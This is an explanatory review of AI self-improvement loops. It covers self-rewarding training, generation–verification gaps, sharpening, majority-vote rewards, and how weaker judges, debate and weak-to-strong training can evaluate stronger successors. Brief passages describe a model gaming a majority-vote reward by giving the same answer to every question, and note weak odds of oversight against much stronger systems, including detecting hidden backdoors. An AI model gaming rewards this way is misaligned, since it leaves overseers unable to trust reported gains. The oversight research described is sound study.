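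Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often notice and fix their own mistakes. They learned to do this from outside information, so they don't contradict the 2023 result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early example, with rewards that depended on whether its final answers matched known solutions, and its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. In 2025, Liwei Kang and colleagues examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, and found that the models mostly confirmed that answer rather than changing it. Much of the benefit of long reasoning therefore seems to come from reaching a better first answer.

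Chen and colleagues found that papers on unaided self-correction had become rare by 2026, and that almost every new system bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as running code or looking up a source. Unaided revision still has some value when an answer has to meet explicit conditions that the model can recheck. It can also improve style. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less to correct the meaning.

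### Training on self-awarded scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put the model's judgment into a training loop. They began by training Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written conversations and on examples of grading based on human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of a set of new prompts.
2. The same model gives every answer a score out of 5.
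3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other, and the new model becomes both writer and judge in the next round.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the grading prompt, which scores an answer by adding up points. The answer earns one point for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, and so on.

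Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares answers. Human-based grading examples had already raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the self-scored rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%, a further gain of only 3 points. The average answer also grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,550, and judges on AlpacaEval 2.0 tended to favour longer answers, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect length.

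Later in 2024, Tianhao Wu and colleagues tried to improve the model's judgment directly with a method called Meta-Rewarding. The model writes several judgments of the same answer, then acts as a "meta-judge" and decides which judgment is better. Training then favours the judgments it chose. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

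However, training pushed the judge's scores towards the top of the scale, because the meta-judge tended to choose judgments that gave high scores. Scores bunched there distinguish less between good and bad answers. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the improvement did not last into later rounds. The meta-judge is not an independent check, because it has the same weights as the judge it corrects.

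These loops trained models to follow instructions, a skill for which a plausible answer is often a good one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. In its version, the model judges individual steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole solution at once.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, provide a way to measure how much a model's judgments can help it. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$. A judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, for instance by keeping answers above a threshold and discarding the rest. The generation–verification gap is the difference in quality between the reweighted answers and the original ones:

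$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The goal of training is to make the model's direct answers as good as its filtered ones, so the gap between the two is roughly what one round can gain.

A model might answer a question correctly in 60% of attempts. If it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 15 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however good the model was at the task.

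The gain from later rounds depends on whether the judge's errors are random. If they are, each round doubles the odds of a right answer, and accuracy goes from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%. If the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time, those are the only wrong answers left after the first round, so filtering again removes nothing and accuracy stays at 75%.

Real models seem to be closer to the second case. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions to GSM8K problems that the models had judged correct. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' solutions also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts, probably because they had filtered out some rare correct solutions.

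After one round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap allowed, because training had also taught them to put answers in the required format. A rise in accuracy can therefore overstate how much a model learned from judging itself.

The gap also varies greatly between tasks. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of factual questions correctly, and using its own judgments raised that by less than a point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the same model solved only 9% but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on sudoku, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

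Combining judging methods can widen the gap. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, one method gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8, while keeping only answers that passed both gave 7.7. Combining methods may let gains continue for longer, but the methods still use the same model and probably miss some of the same errors.

#### What happens if the judge improves too

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how the gap changes during training. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several. Lower values are better, and both are assumed to fall at rates that depend on the gap:

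$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

Here $E$ grows with the gap $U_s - U_v$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, answering catches up with judging, and progress slows exponentially towards a limit. If $\delta$ is the part of the initial gap that training can close, the total improvement in answering is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,\delta$$

A judge that never improves ($\beta = 0$) limits the total to $\delta$. If judging improves half as fast as answering, the total is $2\delta$, and if it improves 90% as fast, $10\delta$. A loop that also trains its judge can therefore go much further, but it still stops unless judging improves at least as fast as answering.

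The curves fit experiments on several models well, but they describe uncertainty rather than error, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also analysed loops that can use an outside verifier a limited number of times. Whether the loop used the verifier early or late made little difference to the final result.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why training a model on its own output should help, since it can't add information about the world that the model lacks. Their explanation is that the model may already contain good answers that it seldom produces. Training makes it more likely to give the answers it already rates highly, which they call sharpening.

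In the simplest version, a model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole answer:

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $\pi$ the model. A model can easily calculate this for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest rating can be very hard. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "A" and 40% with "B". Three continuations of "A" are equally likely, while "B" has only one. Choosing the likeliest word at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 20%, although the answer that begins with "B" has a probability of 40%. Once an answer has a probability above one half, choosing word by word always finds it.

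The model also has to produce its best answer at least occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \operatorname{average}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the answer the model rates highest. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every question, $C$ is 100, and about 460 samples per question give a 99% chance of seeing it. If the probability is one in a million, the loop needs millions of samples. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer.

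They also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step. In several cases, training a model on the answers chosen from these samples preserved the improvement.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that repeats this process, with the current model's log-probabilities as the reward in every round. In a simple case, each round squares the probabilities of all the answers and rescales them to add up to 1. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one a probability of 60%, that probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether the answer is right or wrong.

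The sharpening theory therefore implies a limit. Suppose a model is right in half its attempts on average, but its most likely answer is right on 65% of questions. Perfect sharpening would raise its accuracy to 65% and no further, leaving it confidently wrong on the other 35%. The generation–verification gap implies a different limit, reached when the model can no longer tell its remaining errors from its correct answers. If the model judges answers only by the probability it assigns them, the two limits coincide, because a model that always gives its most likely answer produces no alternatives to choose from.

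### Majority votes and self-made problems

Majority voting is a practical form of sharpening. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues had models attempt each mathematics problem many times, and rewarded the attempts that agreed with the most common final answer. At first, the models' accuracy rose about as fast as it did when they were trained on the correct answers.

With longer training, some runs collapsed. The model learned to give the same final answer to every question. All its attempts then agreed, so it received the maximum reward while solving almost nothing. Shafayat and his co-authors could avoid this by stopping training early or by taking the votes from a fixed earlier model. Using a fixed model makes training more stable, but the improved model then no longer produces better labels for its next round.

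Training can take a model past the limit set by the original model's votes. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used a similar method that year to train models that did better than a majority vote of the original model. Evidently, what a model learns from one problem can correct its vote on another.

Not all of the early gain comes from the votes. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with several kinds of reward. Its score on a standard test rose by 29 points when rewards were based on correct answers, 27 when they were based on majority votes, and 21 when they were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain in that experiment probably came from bringing out habits the model already had. Other model families gained much less from random rewards. Experiments on Qwen models therefore need a random-reward control before anyone can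 credit the gain to self-judgment.

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described in 2025, also generates its own problems. It trains two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger earns rewards for writing questions on which the solver's answers are about evenly split, and the solver trains on those questions, treating its own majority answer as correct. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, which used no human-written problems or solutions.

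Over those rounds, however, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. This decline is likely because the challenger is rewarded for questions that split the solver's answers. Such questions are useful because they are neither too easy nor too hard, but they also make a vote least reliable. If the answers split evenly between two possibilities, the vote gives no information about which is right. In longer runs, performance eventually declined, and it declined sooner in smaller models.

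### Closed and externally verified loops

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that imitation alone has no direction of improvement. If a new model learns only to match the output of its predecessor, the best it can do is become an exact copy. In practice it learns from a limited sample, so it also loses some variety. In a simple model with $N$ samples per round, variety shrinks on average by a factor of

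$$1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

When a model trains on 100 of its own samples each round without selecting among them, half of the diversity in its answers is gone after 69 rounds. Filtering the answers also pushes the model in a particular direction, which can be good or bad depending on the filter.

Outside information can prevent the loss even if its share of the training data falls each round, because the total amount of correction matters more than the share in any one round. If the share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the loop's original error shrinks towards zero, with only 1% left after 99 rounds. If the shares fall faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

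Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 11,250 short rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. They chose 48 rules as targets and gave a program the first eight bits of each target's sequence. The program looked for rules that fit those bits, then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the new bit came from the program's current best guess. In the other two loops, it came from the true sequence, in one at a random position and in the other at the position the program was least sure about.

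| Source of new bits | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own guess | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True bits at random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True bits at uncertain positions | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three loops, the rule the program chose fitted every bit it had accepted, so checking the rule against those bits would not have revealed that the closed loop had failed.

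The result is clear but unsurprising, because picking out one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits of information and the program started with eight. The closed loop never received the rest, while the loop that chose its questions well needed five more bits on average. The experiment also didn't involve a language model. A pretrained model has already absorbed a great deal of information, and the sharpening experiments suggest it may have plenty left to extract.

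Zenil and colleagues accept that a bound on information is not a bound on useful ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, but working out what they imply takes so much computation that a program can improve for a very long time by playing against itself. The rules still determine who wins each game, so the program isn't judging itself. Similarly, in mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. Their objection applies to loops in which the same model supplies the answers, the evidence and the verdict.

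### Loops that report continued gains

Several recent systems appear to escape these limits, but they seem to use information from outside the model. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, which trains a model on programming problems that the model sets itself, without human-written examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and determines the correct outputs. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) describes an agent that learns from hindsight about its own past attempts instead of from a verifier's rewards. Records of those attempts presumably include the environment's responses to the agent's actions, which also come from outside the model.

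The strongest reply comes from Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. Their method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do research tasks, judge the results and improve the way it works. Each cycle has two stages:

1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, with a role for each copy, the order in which they work and what each must report. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the plan.
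2. It then carries out the best plan for each task 18 times and ranks the results. Training on the top 15 teaches the model to work this way without seeing the plan.

Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the trained models' work with the original's on three new tasks. After one cycle the trained model won 53.9% of the comparisons, which is close to even, and after two it won 69.9%. The model also became a better judge, although its training included no examples of judging. Its agreement with the outside models rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%.

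The trained model also seems to have become better at planning. When the original model carried out both its own plans and the trained model's, the trained model's plans won 64% of the time. Because the same model carried out both sets of plans, this is fairly direct evidence that a round of self-training improved the part of the system that proposes improvements.

Results on public benchmarks are more mixed:

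| Measure | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, score out of 10 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers finished | 31 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| MLR-Bench, average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| AstaBench, share of requirements met | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| AstaBench, reports finished | 60 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| AstaBench, average for finished reports | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.1% |
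| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.2% |

The trained model scored higher on both research benchmarks only because it finished more of its papers and reports, and unfinished ones score zero. Finished papers scored no better on average, although the trained model may have finished harder ones. Finishing more often is a real improvement, but it isn't evidence of better research. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell slightly, by about as much as they vary between runs.

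A simple instruction might have achieved much of the first cycle's gain. When neither model received advice on how to work, the trained model won 62.4% of comparisons with the original across 11 tasks. That share fell to 53.5% when Lee and colleagues told both models to organize a team but gave them no plan. The original model could already coordinate copies of itself but almost never did so unprompted. Training made this rare but useful behaviour common, which fits the sharpening theory well.

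MASS also relies on more outside input than its use of one model for every role suggests. GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, people wrote the rules for running a team, and the work drew on public data such as share prices and protein structures. The model could also run its code and see whether it failed. The outside judges' verdicts did not enter the main training loop, so the model selected its own training examples, but it chose them from work already informed by real data and errors from running code.

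In this loop, proposing better plans may have been harder than judging them. Giving the original model GPT-5.5 as its judge helped less than also having GPT-5.5 revise the plans. The judge could inspect working code and numerical results, which is easier than marking an essay.

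## Whether a system can recognize a successor better than itself

A model that grades its own answers is at least judging work at its own level, but a gate has to compare the incumbent with a candidate that may be better. In a loop without outside help, the incumbent is the only available judge. If it can't follow the candidate's reasoning, it may not be able to tell brilliant work from nonsense. A chess beginner likewise can't tell a grandmaster's sacrifice from a blunder by looking at the board. But the beginner can easily find out which of two people plays better by having them play each other.

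### Trust without prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls uncertainty about what a smarter mind will do Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhuman mind. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would try to win and would be good at it. As a program gets stronger, people can become more confident that it will win even though they are less sure of its next move.

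Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You can predict either program's next move equally well, but you would expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

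This works only if you already know which program you are facing, because a single strange move looks the same from a stronger program as from a weaker one. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program made a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Professional commentators suspected a mistake until AlphaGo won the game.

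A system that designs its own successor also has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, as Yudkowsky notes in *Vingean reflection*. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on their knowledge of how it searched for moves. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so a judge has to rely mostly on the candidate's results. A mathematical theory of when one agent should trust another might eventually offer an alternative, but its theorems still have "a long way to go", according to Demski's *Understanding Trust*.

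### Judging by results

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how new versions of its network were tested. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest version played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced the previous best version and generated the games for further training.

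With 400 games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so the 55% needed to pass is two standard errors above even. An equally good challenger would pass about 2% of the time, and one whose true win rate is 52% would pass about 10% of the time. The test added only 400 games to the 25,000 used in each round of training. Training continued from the latest network even if it was rejected, so small gains could accumulate until a challenger was strong enough to pass.

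Identifying the better of two Go programs requires no skill at Go, only the rules for scoring a finished game. An evaluator that relied on human expertise could have chosen the weaker program. Silver and his co-authors trained one network through self-play and another on human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. After three days, the self-taught program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

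AlphaZero, the next program, dropped the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it updated one network continuously and used the latest version to generate games. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero clearly improved without the gate, but the match doesn't show that dropping it helped, because the two programs differed in other ways too.

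A loop can do without a gate if its changes are good on average, and here they probably were. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by looking ahead with a tree search, then trained its network to imitate the result. In the final 40-day version, the network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Each update therefore moved the network towards better play, and the results of the games it played corrected its estimates of who was ahead. An agent rewriting its own code has no similar source of reliably better examples, so it needs a gate more.

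A program can beat another without being the better player. Silver and his co-authors rated AlphaGo partly on games against humans and older programs, because self-play alone would have made its ratings unrealistically high. Later, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by tricking it into blunders instead of playing Go well. A gate that compared only those two programs would have replaced KataGo with a program that specialized in beating it. Testing candidates against a varied set of opponents makes this less likely.

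### Checking what one could not have found

A judge can also recognize better work if answers are easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Frank Nelson Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors of 2^67 − 1, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them. Similarly, if a candidate system factors numbers that the current system cannot, the current system can tell that the candidate is better at factoring without understanding its method.

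Recognizing a successor better than oneself is an extreme case of the generation–verification gap. When the check is exact, the judge's limitations matter little, because the judge only has to run the check and count the successes. The comparison then depends on ordinary statistics, such as how many problems each version attempted. But a program that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain, and a judge that can't read the code well may not notice.

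### Why a weaker judge saves so few labels

An essay, a research plan or medical advice may have no final score or exact check, so the judge has to assess quality directly. A judge that is worse than the candidate can reverse the correct ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for models that are right whenever the judge is right, and in some other cases too.

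Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a designer uses its answers as the key. Model A correctly answers every question the judge got right, plus another 5% of the set, so its true accuracy is 85%. Model B correctly answers the same 80% plus another 15%, so its true accuracy is 95%. Where the judge is wrong, a model can match the key only by being wrong too. Model A therefore matches 95% of the key and Model B only 85%, so the better model gets the lower score.

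A designer can correct the judge by measuring its average error on a small sample with ground-truth labels, then subtracting that error from the judge's average score on a much larger unlabelled sample. The result is right on average, however biased the judge is. Dorner and his co-authors prove that the best possible correction of this general kind makes each true label worth at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

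labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. They also prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The factor $\tau$ is then at most 2. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the designer needs at least half as many true labels as without it.

A good model makes few mistakes, so measuring its accuracy means counting rare errors. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many errors, and without true labels nobody can tell the judge's errors from the model's.

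Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 right ones. This gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and a factor of 1.8, so 1,000 true labels are as informative as 1,800 would be without the judge. If the judge instead catches only 50 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 50 right ones, it is still right 900 times, but the factor falls to 1.25.

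The limit is looser if the judge is better at judging than the model is at the task. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could make each true label worth up to 20, which is why tasks with easy checks are valuable. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, this factor stayed below 2 for yes-or-no verdicts, and often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. These tests used models from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, not on the models' overall level.

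A gate often asks a judge which of two versions gave the better answer. If the versions are about equally good, each wins about half the time, and a judge can easily be right more often than that. The limit of 2 then no longer applies, but the correlation still matters. If the judge agrees with experts on a share $a$ of comparisons and favours neither version, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{4a(1-a)}$$

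This comes to 1.96 at 85% agreement, the rate for the judges used on MT-Bench, and 2.8 at 90%. A weaker judge can therefore save some expert labour in close comparisons, but it can't replace the experts. A loop with no true labels can't measure its judge's error.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

A common bias in judges is a preference for their own work. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a judge may give its own answers higher scores when they really are better.

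In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having several judges rank the same answers. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told which model had written each one. If a judge placed its own answer third and the other judges placed it fifth on average, that counted as a bias of two places.

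All eight models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. It put its own answers around second place on average, while the other judges put them between fourth and fifth. If it had been the only judge in a gate, it would probably have rejected several models that the rest of the panel considered better. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges seem to favour a familiar style or approach rather than their own name.

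The weakest models were better at recognizing when their rivals' answers were stronger. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 19% of competing ones, with a bias of 0.32 places in their favor. This suggests that a weak judge can recognize much better answers even when it slightly overrates its own. It may do so for the wrong reasons, though, since a doubling in answer length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the rankings show what the models agree on, not which advice was medically best.

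Results from other tests are less uniform. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in models that also process images, and signs that Qwen-based models favour one another.

The effect on a self-improvement loop is therefore hard to predict. The current system might reject a better successor because the successor's answers look unfamiliar. If both come from the same model family, the current system might instead favour the successor for exaggerating a style they share.

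### Judges facing stronger models

A judge can also become out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to tell right solutions from wrong ones on olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judges trained on solutions from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then marked solutions from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. In each comparison, the judge had to choose between a right and a wrong solution by the same model.

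In all nine combinations of judge and training method, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' solutions. Training them on newer solutions instead raised their accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. So the decline was gradual, and fresh training data could reverse much of it. But Singh and colleagues could label that data only because they already had the correct answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges.

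### Help from a critic

A judge that can't find an error may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

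Debate has worked best when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, compared with 60% without help. The benefit has usually been smaller when the judge can see all the evidence but is worse than the debaters at reasoning about it. A system judging its successor is closer to this second case.

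Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that situation on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. They measured judging with an F1 score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

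Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In one of the three pairs that improved, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the model it judged solved 62.5%. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31% when a critic took part.

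One round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so the method takes fairly little compute. It could suit a self-improvement loop, because a successor could supply the criticism that its weaker judge needs. That assumes the successor really tries to find faults in its own work. Both tasks had known answers, so it's uncertain whether the method would work as well for essays or research plans.

The best way to help a judge may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges by 6.3% but made stronger judges 2.8% to 3.7% worse. These results come from a single pair of models.

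Help also becomes less effective as the gap between overseer and system grows. In 2025 Joshua Engels and three colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one used for chess. They estimated 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other tasks, including finding a backdoor hidden in code.

### Smaller questions and weaker teachers

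Another approach is to divide a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, which uses each reward model to help train a more capable one.

Both methods can help a judge evaluate work it couldn't evaluate unaided, but errors add up. If an argument has 20 steps and the judge has a 99% chance of being right about each, independently, it has only an 82% chance of being right about all of them. Some work may also be hard to judge in parts. A judge could approve every paragraph of a research plan without noticing that the whole project addresses the wrong question.

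Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, doesn't require the judge to be right about every example. A weak model labels the data, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may learn the general task instead of copying its teacher's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

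$$PGR = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 74% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With a method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. But in predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to judging quality by opinion, strong models trained on weak labels typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has, much like sharpening.

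Weak-to-strong training shows that a weak teacher can help produce a model better than itself, but not that the teacher can recognize the improvement. Measuring how much of the gap between weak and strong performance the student has recovered requires true labels. A teacher that used its own labels instead would count every correction the student made as an error.

### When tests stop telling systems apart

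A weaker system can reliably tell that a successor is better when the advantage shows up in results or in answers it can check. It can also tell that a successor is better at making further improvements, if it can wait to see how the successor's descendants perform. If it has only its own opinion to go on, it can probably detect a large difference in quality, but its errors and preferences can easily hide a small one. The hardest advantages to detect are those that take years to appear, such as better judgment about which research to pursue or a lower risk of rare disasters.

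Even a perfect evaluator needs tasks on which the two versions perform differently, and on a fixed benchmark these become scarce as the system improves. Suppose a successor fails half as often as the incumbent and never fails where the incumbent succeeds. If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, a set of 30 will on average include six that only the successor solves. That is fairly good evidence, since if two equally good versions differed on six tasks, the successor would win all six only one time in 64. If the incumbent fails only 2% of tasks, finding six takes about 600 tasks, and mistakes in the answer key can then outnumber the real differences. When Elasky and colleagues looked for suitable benchmarks, they found that most either were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels.

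Competitive games delay this problem, because a stronger player also provides a stronger opponent, but they too can become less informative as more of them end in draws. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading program, and drew the other 72. If the better of two players wins 60% of decisive games, it takes about 96 decisive games to put that win rate 1.96 standard errors above 50%. That means about 340 games in total if 28% are decisive, and about 9,600 if only 1% are. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, but by then there would be no better chess player to find.

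Many practical measures have no such limit within reach. A program can run faster, a proof can settle a harder conjecture, and there are always larger numbers to factor. Designers can keep making these tasks harder while the results stay easy to check, although each test may take more computation to run. Work judged by opinion also has plenty of hard tasks, but the judge may be unable to grade them. A self-improvement loop in such a field could stop detecting improvements long before its successors stop getting better.
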